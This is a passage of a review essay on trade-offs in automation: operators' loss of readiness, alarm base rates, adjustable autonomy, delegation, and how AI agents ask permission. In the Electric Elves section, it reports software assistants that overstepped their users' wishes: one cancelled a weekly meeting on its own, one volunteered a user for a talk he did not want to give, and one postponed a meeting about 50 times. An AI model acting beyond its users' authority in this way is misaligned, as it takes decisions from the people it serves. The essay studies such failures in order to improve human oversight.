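The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the higher degree of automation went beyond helping people understand the situation and began to choose actions for them. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, since the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of events, which helps them when the machine stops. If the pattern holds, a designer could automate the ship's lookout freely and be much more careful about automating its turns.

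The analysis also did not support the common advice to choose a medium level of automation. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, so there was no level below which the benefits came without added risk.

These numbers give designers only limited guidance. A correlation of −0.34 shows the direction of an effect, but not how many more failures people miss or how many seconds they lose. The breakdowns in the second row were complete, so people had to do the whole task themselves. A single wrong answer that a machine gives without warning may be harder to catch. The analysis also compared degrees of automation rather than reliability, so it is only indirect evidence that a more reliable machine leaves people less ready to take over.

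### The dispute over skilled operators

Jamieson and Skraaning had objected that few of the 18 experiments used professionals. In 2019 they published their own experiment with nuclear plant operators in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Crews in a full-scale control-room simulator carried out realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of support, but there was no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

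Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The computer support, whose degree the researchers varied, went on working.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings mattered. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings did show more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
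- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in how they handled failures.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

The last point also affects Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier critique, which listed a result from this experiment under routine performance. Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the published study that it included no measure of routine performance.

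The objection about the valve is the most damaging. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose automation they have come to depend on, and these crews never lost theirs. Good computer support could well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. The result still matters to designers, because operators often have to handle plant faults while the automation works as intended.

The objection about sample size is weaker than it looks. A small experiment can miss a real effect, which might explain why the crews handled failures equally well in all conditions. But a small sample doesn't easily explain a large, statistically significant rise in situation awareness, the opposite of what was predicted. To explain that rise, Wickens and colleagues have to rely on their objection to the measure, which is reasonable because knowing which readings matter is partly knowing the plant.

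In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points and kept their conclusion. In 2024 they published a classification of automation failures, which they developed after studying several airline accidents. This was a sensible next step, because much of the argument had been about what counts as an automation failure.

Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still an open question whether the effect applies to real work, although they note that aviation accident reports often cite the same causes. Others have been less careful. Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, list the trade-off among the standard problems with automation, and Johnson (2025) writes that earlier research shows it clearly. The trade-off is fairly well supported for people with a few hours' training on laboratory tasks. For professionals,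 designers should treat it as a risk to test for in the particular system, without assuming that it will occur or that expertise will prevent it.

### When a better machine gives a worse result

Simple arithmetic shows how much a loss of readiness could matter. Let p be the share of cases in which the machine fails, and c the share of those failures that a person catches in time. The share of cases that end in an uncaught failure is then

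uncaught failures = p(1 − c).

In a hypothetical example, a ship's software makes 10,000 decisions about avoiding other vessels and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. If the operator catches 80% of these errors, 20 are missed.

The software company then halves the error rate to 0.5%. The operator now sees half as many errors, checks less often, and catches only 30% of them. Of the 50 wrong decisions, 35 get through, which is 75% more than before the software improved.

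To do better than the original arrangement with an operator who catches only 30%, the software's error rate p must satisfy

p × 0.7 < 0.002, so p < 0.29% approximately.

The software therefore has to be about three and a half times as reliable as it was before the team gains anything.

| Software gets wrong | Operator catches | Uncaught failures per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 20 |
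| 0.5% | 30% | 35 |
| 0.29% | 30% | about 20 |
| 0.2% | nobody is watching | 20 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 7 |

The table also shows the limits of the conundrum. Once the software gets fewer than 0.2% of decisions wrong, it does better with nobody watching than the original software did with a good operator. The danger is in the range where the software is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still needs them to catch its errors. Endsley likewise limits her claim to systems that need human oversight to perform well.

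No experiment described here shows that c falls from 80% to 30%, or by any other particular amount, when a machine improves. If c fell only to 70%, halving the error rate would reduce the uncaught failures from 20 to 15. The designer has to measure c by testing the system with the people who will use it.

The value of c could also fall without any complacency, because engineers tend to fix the errors that are easiest to recognise, and those that remain may be harder for an operator to recognise too. A value of c measured on last year's software would then be too high for this year's.

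The formula also treats every failure as equally serious, although a single collision may matter more than a hundred needless detours. It leaves out cases in which the operator overrules a correct decision. If the operator in the example wrongly vetoed one correct turn in every thousand, that would add about ten mistakes per 10,000 decisions to the 20 that got through at the start.

### False alarms and missed events

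Alarms are the usual remedy for poor attention. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, and if necessary "alarms on alarms", since someone also has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. But she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators more than help them.

When an event is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in one case out of 1,000, and the detector sounds an alarm for 99% of these events and for 1% of the cases where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 cases, it detects 99 of the 100 real events and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 cases. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

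An operator who has checked ten alarms and found nothing will probably be slower to check the eleventh. This is reasonable given the alarm's record, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. The same reasoning can lead people to ignore or switch off an alarm that would have saved them.

The designer can make the alarm less sensitive. Suppose this reduces false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless cases, but also reduces detection from 99% to 90%. In the same 100,000 cases, the alarm now sounds 190 times, and 90 of those alarms, or 47%, are real. However, it misses ten events instead of one.

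Which setting is better depends on how operators respond. If they responded to every alarm in time, they would catch 99 events with the sensitive setting and 90 with the other. But if they responded to only half of the sensitive alarm's warnings and nine-tenths of the other's, they would catch about 50 events with the sensitive setting and 81 with the other. An engineer who tests the alarm without an operator will choose the sensitive setting, even though it may work worse with one.

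A better sensor could reduce both false alarms and misses, so a designer should first check that the current alarm isn't a dominated design. With a given sensor, however, reducing one type of error generally increases the other.

Making the machine more reliable also makes its alarms less believable. If engineers reduce dangerous events from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and keep the sensitive alarm, only about 1% of its warnings will be real. The operator of the better machine therefore has less practice and less reason to respond when the alarm sounds. The designer would have to choose the alarm's setting again each time the machine improves, which is easy to forget if nobody recorded the event rate used to choose the original setting.

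A system can also give too many useful alarms. Lachter and colleagues tested a ground station where each participant monitored 30 aircraft with help from automation. Participants liked the station's announcements but thought there were too many. Designers can also make people less dependent on alarms by showing them more of what the machine is doing, but people then have to find time to read that information.

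### Drivers and people who supervise AI agents

The public faces the conundrum in cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine the research on these cars because its findings were mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, as one would expect from the conundrum, but others did not. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

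In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. But a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still steer the wrong way because, as Bainbridge explained, they have not had time to work out what is happening. The c in the formula counts the failures that people correct in time, so c can't be worked out from takeover times alone.

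The argument for AI agents is so far mostly by analogy. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software engineer's blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work done by AI agents while a person monitors them and intervenes if something goes wrong. Feng and colleagues' worry about rubber-stamping is a version of the same concern.

A programmer who reviews an agent's code all day writes less of their own, so they may lose the skill they need to find the agent's errors. They will also probably read a change less carefully if the last fifty were fine. Both effects resemble what Bainbridge described in plant operators. But the programmer often does not need to take over within seconds. They can leave a change until the afternoon, run tests on it or ask a colleague. Bainbridge's point about time applies fully only when the agent's actions take effect at once and are hard to reverse, such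 as sending payments or controlling equipment.

People who supervise agents also have to deal with hidden mistakes more often than plant operators did. A fault in a plant usually shows up eventually in a temperature or pressure reading, but an agent's mistaken report can read as fluently as a correct one. The supervisor may have to redo part of the work to find the mistake, and the time this takes is harder to justify when the agent has been more reliable.

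## What it costs to involve a person

Any part a person plays in a decision takes time, including checking a machine's work. The machine may have to wait for an answer, and the person has to interrupt something else to give one. If the machine asks less often to reduce the person's workload, its behavior may become harder for them to predict. Designers can usually reduce delay, workload or unpredictability, but often only by increasing one of the others.

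### When nobody answers

A system with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides for itself while it is running, by passing decisions to people or taking them back. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed a method for this after simpler methods failed in their own office (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2011). In 2000, their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each member a software assistant named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user generally knew better than Friday, but asking was an interruption, and if the user didn't answer, colleagues could be left waiting in the meeting room.

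The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues turned up to meetings and waited for news that never came. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. One user's Friday then cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the limit ran out. Another volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it had learned a rule that did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

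In these versions, the machine could only decide alone or hand the decision over and wait. Scerri and colleagues let it plan a sequence of steps instead. It can give a person the decision for a limited time and take it back if there is no answer. It can also make more time for an answer by changing its arrangements with the rest of the team, for example with a single, sufficiently long postponement of the meeting. The best sequence depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to make it, how much harm delay would do, and how much harm changing the arrangements would do.

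### The formula

Suppose the machine asks a person at time 0 and takes the decision back at time T if they have not answered. The expected utility of this plan is its average value over all the ways it could turn out:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

Here,

- EU is the expected utility;
- t is the time since the machine asked;
- P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, so the area under it between two times is the chance that the answer comes between them;
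- S(T) is the chance that the person has not answered by time T;
- Qₕ(t) is the expected quality of the person's decision at time t, which weighs each possible decision by how likely it is and how much good or harm it would do;
- Qₐ(T) is the expected quality of the machine's own decision at time T;
- W(t) is the cost of leaving the decision unmade until time t.

The integral covers cases where the person answers in time, and the last term covers cases where the machine decides. The formula gives the value of deciding at once if T is zero, and the value of waiting however long the answer takes if T is infinite.

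Buying time sets back the clock that determines the waiting cost, for a fixed price. If the machine buys an amount of time v at time Δ, for a price c, a decision of quality Q(t) at a later time t is worth

Q(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] − c.

W(Δ) is the waiting cost that has already built up, and the square brackets contain the cost that builds up afterwards on the delayed clock.

An invented example shows how the plans compare. A meeting is due to start and one member is missing. Her assistant has to tell the others whether to begin without her. Her decision would be worth 100 and the assistant's 60. When she is at her desk, she has a 50% chance of answering in any five-minute period, and for simplicity her answer always arrives at the end of the period. Keeping the others waiting costs 5 after five minutes, 20 after ten, 50 after fifteen, and 150 from twenty minutes on, because the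 meeting is then lost. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes costs 10, and nobody waits in the room during that time.

If the assistant asks her and takes the decision back after ten minutes, the expected utility is

0.5 × (100 − 5) + 0.25 × (100 − 20) + 0.25 × (60 − 20) = 77.5.

The table compares this with other plans, and with the same plans when she is away from her desk and has only a 10% chance of answering in each period.

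| Plan | At her desk | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 60 | 60 |
| Ask, and take the decision back after 5 minutes | 75 | 59 |
| Ask, and take it back after 10 minutes | 77.5 | 49.1 |
| Ask, and wait however long it takes | 67.5 | −15.7 |
| Postpone by 15 minutes, ask, and decide at the new time if there is no answer | 85 | 60.8 |

When she is at her desk, postponing and asking is clearly the best plan. When she is away, it beats deciding at once by less than a point, and waiting for her without postponing makes things worse. If postponing took off 25 points instead of 10, the value of postponing and asking when she is at her desk would fall to 70, and the assistant would do better to ask and wait ten minutes. Scerri and colleagues show more generally that no single plan is best in all circumstances.

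They also work out that the machine should take a decision back once the expected cost of waiting any longer exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If the waiting cost rises at a steady rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, waiting is as worthwhile after half an hour as it was at the start, so a machine that was right to ask has no reason to give up. A time limit makes sense if each further minute of delay costs more than the last, or if a long silence suggests that the person is not going to answer.

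Both are likely on the ship whose operator has 20 seconds to veto a turn. Delay becomes rapidly more dangerous as the vessels get closer, and an operator who has not responded after 15 seconds may be busy with another ship. The software could gain time by slowing the ship when it announces the turn.

### How the office assistants did

The researchers implemented the method with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists a situation's possible states, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how good or bad the results are. A computer uses this information to calculate the best action in every state. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states. The researchers estimated that a user took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld computer.

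For a small meeting with the user in the office, the formula's value was 41.9 for asking and later taking the decision back, 14.8 for deciding at once and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting in which the user played a passive part and was out of the department, the value was 14.6 for both asking first and deciding at once.

Ten people used the system between June and December 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users about half were delayed or cancelled. The assistants usually made at least half of the delays without asking. They never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier versions, and their remaining errors were mostly small ones, such as asking a few minutes too early. People sent each other very few emails about late meetings. But some users disliked having their location posted on a web page, and some began arriving a minute or two early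 in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the formula itself. The researchers were among their own users, had no comparison group, and had already seen the earlier mistakes when they set the costs. For example, their model gave a fourth postponement an infinite cost, so an assistant could hardly postpone a meeting 50 times again. The improvement may owe as much to the designers' judgement as to the calculation. Still, to use the method, they had to write that judgement down as numbers, which other people could then dispute.

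In one of their simulations, as the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the number of states in which Friday would ask its user rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, mistakes did little harm and Friday decided alone. When it was very high, waiting for an answer that might not come was too risky, so Friday again decided alone, even though its decisions were poor. A machine designed this way may consult people least when a mistake would do the most harm, which should worry designers who want people involved in the most serious decisions. Deciding alone is reasonable if delay is what makes the situation dangerous, as with an airbag. But a designer who overestimates the harm of delay will remove people from the decision without meaning to.

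Users could partly protect themselves against this by forbidding particular actions in particular situations. Some ruled out moving meetings to lunchtime, and some required their assistant to ask them in certain cases. The computer then looked for the best plan that obeyed these rules. Users did not need to understand the formula to set the rules, and they often knew things about themselves that the designers did not, for example that they always answered when they were in the office.

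The model also included a penalty for each interruption, which was higher for a message to a mobile phone than for a window on the user's screen. But the assistants planned each meeting separately, and a penalty per message does not capture how the tenth message in an hour may disrupt the user far more than the first.

### Competence, workload and unpredictability

A shorter wait does not reduce the work of making the decision. Designers can reduce that work by letting the machine decide more, but then the person is less able to predict what it will do. In *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) describe this as a trade-off among competence, workload and unpredictability. Competence is the ability of the person and machine together to do the right thing in a range of situations, and unpredictability is how hard it is for the person to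 foresee what the machine will do.

For example, a ship that stops whenever it meets another vessel is easy to predict and gives its operator little work, but it is not very competent. A more competent ship must treat a ferry differently from an anchored barge, and either the operator or the software must decide which response suits each encounter. Leaving the decision to the software reduces the operator's workload but makes the ship's next move harder for the operator to predict. The designer can reduce both workload and unpredictability only by accepting a less competent ship.

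The argument holds only if designers change nothing except who does what. A better display might let the operator make the same decision with half the effort, and a better sensor might make the decision unnecessary. Either change would lower workload without making the ship less predictable or less competent. Before choosing which of these three properties to sacrifice, a designer should therefore check whether another design would improve at least one without worsening the others.

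Unpredictability can also add to workload, because an operator who cannot foresee what a machine will do has to watch it more closely. This may take more effort than the machine saves. Charles Billings and David Woods raised a related objection in 1994 to automation that changes its own role, warning that users might find it unpredictable and that it might increase the workload it was meant to reduce.

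People seem to value predictability even in ordinary software. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) found that when an interface adapts to its users, making the changes more predictable or more accurate strongly improves satisfaction. Greater accuracy also improved people's performance and led them to use the adaptive part more. A design team with limited money may therefore have to choose between making the changes more accurate and making them more predictable.

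### Who changes the division of work

Adaptive automation changes its own role, while adaptable automation lets the user change it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) compares the two for soldiers who supervise several uncrewed vehicles. An adaptive system spares soldiers from deciding when they need help, but help may start or stop unexpectedly. An adaptable system avoids these surprises, but soldiers have to judge how busy they are and reassign tasks when they may already have too much to do.

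An adaptive system needs some sign that it should change its role. It can respond to an event, such as an incoming missile, to measurements of how well the person is performing, or to physical signs such as heart rate. It can also use a model that predicts when people will struggle, or combine several of these methods. An event is usually the easiest trigger for the person to anticipate, but it doesn't show how that person is coping.

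One experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite used an event of this kind. Military air traffic controllers had a computer aid that worked out how aircraft should descend. It either ran all the time or came on only when traffic passed a certain density. The controllers' pupil and heart rate measurements indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic. This suggests that help can be a burden to people who do not need it. Controllers can also see traffic building up, so they may not have been surprised when the aid came on.

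Another experiment tested automation that responded to each participant's performance. Participants identified targets in a drone's pictures, found new routes for a ground vehicle, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. In the manual condition, they did everything themselves. In another, software took over identifying targets at a fixed point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if a participant had been noticing fewer than half of the changes on the map. Once the software had started, participants noticed more changes in both automated conditions than in the manual one, and the most in the adaptive condition. Their answers to questions about enemy threats followed the same pattern. They also rated their workload lower in both automated conditions than in the manual one.

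The results support giving help to people who are struggling, but they do not show that the machine should decide when to help, because no condition let participants call for help themselves. The researchers also acknowledge that measuring someone's performance takes between tens of seconds and many minutes, so a soldier may be overloaded and recover before the system notices, and then receive help just as it becomes unnecessary. Physical signs change faster, but as of 2007 nobody had shown that the instruments for measuring them were reliable enough for rough field conditions.

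Johnson cites laboratory work in which adaptive automation improved performance and supported situation awareness compared with fully manual and fully automatic control. Any intermediate design should be compared with those two extremes, but a designer choosing between adaptive and adaptable automation needs them compared with each other.

Designers can also let the system initiate a change while the person keeps control over it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that an adaptive system should at first ask permission before taking over a task, or announce that it will take over unless the person objects. They would let it act without permission only for particular safety responses. Asking permission makes the change easier to foresee but gives the person another request to handle when they are already busy.

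Midwood proposes matching the aircraft's response to the strength of the evidence that a pilot is overloaded. If the evidence is weak, the aircraft only keeps monitoring or seeks confirmation. If it is moderate, the aircraft simplifies the display or postpones a task. Only strong evidence of a severe danger would justify proposing to transfer a task or starting a safety mode that people had authorised in advance. This would limit the damage from a wrong guess, since a simplified display is easier to reverse than a sudden change of control. Midwood presents this as a proposal to test, and predicts that abrupt transfers would still be necessary when there is no time for anything else.

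### Delegating a task with authority

Managers deal with the same problem by delegating. They hand over a whole task, set some limits and leave the details to the other person. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) applies this to machines. Its system, Playbook, is named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. With a single command, an operator can tell a drone to fly over a target and photograph it. The software then chooses an aircraft, plans the route and flies it. An operator who cares about the route can instead specify each point along it.

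Miller describes what the operator hands over in terms of the breadth of the task, the resources the machine may use and the authority it has to decide. He distinguishes seven degrees of authority:

- **Full:** the machine decides and acts, and need not report.
- **Inform:** it decides and acts, but must report what it did.
- **Override:** it acts unless the supervisor steps in.
- **Approval:** it makes a plan and waits for the supervisor to approve it.
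- **Recommend:** it suggests a plan, and the supervisor decides what to do and who will do it.
- **Monitor:** the supervisor plans, and the machine offers criticism.
- **None:** the supervisor keeps the task.

This resembles the ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank, but Miller applies it to each part of a task separately. A drone might need approval to take off, have full authority over its route, and only recommend which photographs to take. The operator can make these choices before the mission, when there is time to think.

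Miller argues that delegation saves no workload unless it includes some authority. An operator who has to make every choice about the route is still doing the planning, even if the software could have done it, and has to deal with the software as well.

Delegation is a form of adaptable automation, because the person decides what to hand over. It takes less effort than switching functions on and off one at a time, because one command can settle many decisions. But competence, workload and unpredictability still conflict. An operator who gives only a destination cannot know which route the drone will take, and ruling out more routes in advance takes more work. The operator's understanding of what each task includes also has to match the software's definition, and the operator has to learn these definitions before the mission.

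Miller concedes that the override level may be unworkable in some systems, because nothing guarantees that a person can step in soon enough. He leaves that problem to the supervisor, who might need help with it. The evidence for delegation is also limited. Miller and Parasuraman illustrated delegation with a prototype and an example of its use for planning drone missions. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, early studies of people supervising several vehicles found some benefits, but nobody yet knew whether these would last under heavy workload and stress.

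### An experiment with four levels of autonomy

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested how much work people save when a machine takes over more of a decision. They analysed results from 41 people with an average age of 24, most of whom had little or no experience with drones. Each participant worked with four simulated drones that flew themselves, searched possible convoy routes for soldiers and took pictures. The participant and the drones together had to classify each person found as a friend, an enemy or neither, and the participant then had to choose a route free of enemies. About 92% of the drones' detections and 92% of their classifications were right.

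Everyone completed one five-minute mission under each of four conditions, in varying order:

- **Manual:** the participant classified every picture.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested an answer, and the participant still had to select one.
- **Consent:** the drone's answer was already selected, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone recorded its answer, and the participant could review and change it afterwards.

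The last condition's name is slightly misleading, because the drone did not wait for a veto. The condition corresponds to level 7 on the ten-level scale.

| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Stress score | Workload score | Participants who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 10.1 | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 10.6 | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 7.4 | 54.0 | 1 |
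| Veto | 88.5% | 8.0 | 52.6 | 2 |

Workload was almost the same with advice as without it. This fits Miller's argument, because the drone did the extra work of classifying each target but had no authority to decide, so participants still had to examine the pictures. One said "it still feels like manual". Participants also rated advice as less effective than no help with classification.

Accuracy was significantly higher, and stress and workload significantly lower, with consent than with advice. The person had the final say in both conditions, and the drone offered the same information. The main difference was that the answer was already filled in with consent. So the drawbacks of involving a person depend partly on small details of the screen, which designers may not think of as decisions about human control.

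Some of the saving may come from people checking less, so it doesn't show that designers should always fill in the answer. Participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected at each higher level of autonomy. They left the most in the veto condition, where they also found the fewest of the targets the drones had missed. This fits the loss of readiness that other researchers have found in people who supervise reliable machines.

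Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent because it lowered workload without removing people from the decision. That is a sensible choice for this task, but the evidence for consent over veto is weak. The two did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy, stress or workload. Each mission contained only two wrong labels, and participants chose only seven wrong routes in the whole experiment. The researchers also say that consent was best for correcting wrong labels, which seems to conflict with their finding that people corrected fewer as autonomy rose. The missions were short and the participants were mostly novices, so the experiment cannot show what people do after confirming a drone's answers for months.

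### How much to explain

Transparency is how far a system shows what it is doing, why, what it will do next and how uncertain its results are. It might make a machine's work easier to check, but explanations take time to read. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people any mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why. For example, an operator who follows every step of a route calculation saves little or no effort compared with planning the route.

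Miller thinks that what a person has delegated should determine what the machine reports to them. Suppose an operator instructs a ship to reach port by noon and stay two miles from any fishing fleet. The operator does not need to hear about each change of course, but does need to know at once if the ship can no longer meet both conditions. The instructions also give the operator some idea of what to expect, so the ship can omit much from its reports.

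Midwood agrees that disclosing information indiscriminately can add workload. He thinks a recommendation to a pilot in combat may be most useful with just a reason, a level of confidence and the next action. This is plausible, but a designer still has to find out how long a pilot takes to read these three items.

In the experiment with the drone's route planner, showing reasons doubled compliance, but this does not settle whether explanations are worth the time and effort they take. Lyons and colleagues report results for compliance and trust but give no figures for workload or decision time. Greater compliance is also a benefit only if the planner is right, because a persuasive explanation of a bad route would do harm.

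Another experiment compared giving people information with recommending what to do. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battle in which participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One computer aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, but did not rank them. Other aids ranked all the pairings, gave the best three or gave only the best one. Each aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

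When the aids were right, all of them made people's decisions more accurate, and the ones that ranked or recommended pairings helped most. Good recommendations also made people significantly faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all the rankings and recommendations, but not with the plain list. The harm was greater with aids that were right 80% of the time than with those right 60% of the time.

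According to the researchers, people with the plain list still had to weigh the options themselves, which took longer but protected them from bad advice. Designers can save time by letting the machine weigh the options, but people then lose a chance to notice its mistakes. An explanation will help most if it gives people the facts they need to compare the options quickly, such as the distance to each unit. A fluent argument for the machine's answer may take just as long to read without helping them check it.

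### AI agents that ask permission

All of these drawbacks arise when an AI agent asks its user for permission before it acts. A coding agent may pause before running a command, and an office agent may pause before sending an email. The pause gives the user control over the action, but the agent does nothing while it waits, and the user has to leave other work to answer. After enough requests, the user may stop reading them and become the rubber stamp that Feng and colleagues feared.

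An agent that asks about every action can therefore give its user less control than one that asks about only some. Suppose an agent plans 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the user needs 20 seconds to read each request properly. Reading them all would take more than five and a half hours. A user who reads only one request in five, and recognises every harmful action they read about, will stop two of the ten. Now suppose the agent asks only about the 100 actions its developers consider risky, which include eight of the harmful ones. A user who reads 90% of these requests will stop about seven harmful actions in half an hour.

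These numbers are invented, and the comparison could go the other way. A very careful user who read all 1,000 requests would stop all ten harmful actions, but with the shorter list, two of them would go ahead without anyone having a chance to object. Whether the system should ask less often depends on how well developers can identify risky actions and how much users read.

Developers cannot tell from approval rates how much users read. In this example, a perfect reader would approve 99% of requests, and someone who never read anything would approve 100%. A very high approval rate could mean that the agent is behaving well or that nobody is checking. Developers would learn more by deliberately including some harmful requests, in a safe setting, and counting how many users refuse. They could also record how long users take to answer, since someone who approves a long command within a second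 has not read it.

An agent also needs a plan for when nobody answers. The office assistant that cancelled a weekly meeting shows the danger of letting an agent act on its best guess when a time limit expires. If a coding agent wants to delete a database and the user has gone home, it should leave the database alone and work on something else, or work on a copy until the user replies. An agent can often take reversible actions without asking, as Zheng and colleagues allow, which leaves the user more attention for other requests.

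Users can decide in advance what an agent should ask about, or the agent can judge for itself when to ask. A rule such as "ask before emailing anyone outside the company" is adaptable automation. It is easy to predict, but the user has to think of it beforehand, and it will sometimes stop a harmless message. An agent that judges each case can ask less often and notice dangers the user never thought of. But when it doesn't ask, the user can't tell whether the action is safe or the agent has missed the danger. A reasonable compromise is to let users set fixed rules for actions that could do serious damage and are hard to undo, and let the agent use its judgement within those rules. The users of Electric Elves did much the same when they ruled out meetings at lunchtime and let their assistants choose among the remaining times.

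## Five trade-offs at the level of the whole mission

A machine's design also affects people who never operate it. A drone that flies itself leaves its pilot with less to do, but if it sends back twice as much video, somebody else has to watch the extra footage. A designer who measures only the pilot's workload will count this as a gain. In 2012 the Defense Science Board told the US military to stop using "levels of autonomy" and proposed a framework meant to catch such effects. It wanted programmes to state their trade-offs in the requirements, examine them again during design, and answer questions about them when officials decided whether to approve the programme.

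The framework consists of three views of a design, which the Board offered as a starting point for others to refine.

### Who uses the autonomy, and when

The first view divides the users by rank. Vehicle operators steer, run the sensors and monitor the vehicle's condition. Team leaders plan missions and coordinate several vehicles, while mission commanders assess the overall situation and prepare for problems. At each rank, a person, a computer or both together can perform each function, so listing the functions shows where people still do everything by hand. According to the Board, most autonomy in 2012 helped vehicle operators. Commanders might have to match dozens of aircraft, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. They did this largely by hand, although computers are well suited to it.

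There were also gaps at the lowest level, where the small drones that soldiers operated in the field often needed two people, one to fly and one to watch the video. The Board thought existing software could let one part-time operator handle several drones by telling each one what to look for and where.

The second view divides the mission into a beginning, a middle and an end. Before take-off, software can plan the route and people can set limits on what it may decide. During the flight, it can follow the route and watch for changes that make the plan obsolete. At the end, it can land the aircraft and start sorting the data. The Board found that designers had mostly automated the part where everything goes to plan. A cargo ship's operator might let the ship steer itself for three days at sea, but want to approve every manoeuvre in the last hour before port.

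These two views mainly describe how people and machines divide the work. The third concerns the consequences. The Board compares autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do, and names five trade-offs that can burst it if designers neglect them:

| Name | Trade-off | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimality against resilience | More precise results in situations the designers understand | More brittleness |
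| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | Sticking to a wrong plan, or difficulty revising it |
| Impact | Centralised against distributed action | Actions suited to the right level of command | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | A balance between the area covered and the detail seen | Too much data and slower decisions |
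| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, because the handling of risk suits the goals and the context | Breakdown of collaboration and coordination |

### Optimality against resilience

An optimal plan is the best one for a particular model of the world. If the model is wrong about the weather or the enemy, the plan may do worse than a rougher one that left some slack. Resilience is the ability to keep working and adapt when the model is wrong. Decision makers can also use up the slack. The Board points out that a new capability encourages them to pursue goals near the limit of what it can do, which leaves little in reserve for surprises.

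Suppose one route planner scores 100 in expected conditions and 20 in unexpected ones, while another scores 90 and 70. The second is better on average if more than one mission in six involves unexpected conditions. Engineers who tested the planners only in expected conditions would choose the first.

The Board's example is the demand for drone surveillance. Planners expected 20 "orbits", or patrols that keep an aircraft over an area, mainly to find and track targets. Demand then grew to 85 orbits, 24 hours a day, with broader sensor coverage than planned, which was more than the designers had provided for. The Board reports that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. If each of the 85 orbits needed that many, the total would be 14,450 people. The Air Force called staffing its uncrewed aircraft its most critical staffing problem.

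The example shows that autonomy can require far more people than planners expect, but it is weak evidence that optimisation made the drones brittle. The Board does not say how many people supported a patrol when there were fewer orbits, so the growth in demand may not have raised the number. It also says that these drones began as remotely piloted demonstrators, whose designers gave little thought to what software could take over. Too little automation could therefore account for many of the 170 people. Some of them may even have made the system more resilient, since the usual response when a drone performed badly in a new use was to add people.

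The warning signs are occasional surprising breakdowns, staffing or training costs above what the programme promised, and a gradual rise in the cost of complexity.

### Efficiency against thoroughness

An efficient planner saves computing time by relying on prior knowledge and expectations, which can prevent it from detecting that the situation has changed. Even if the operator notices the change, a fast algorithm may not search widely enough to find a good new plan.

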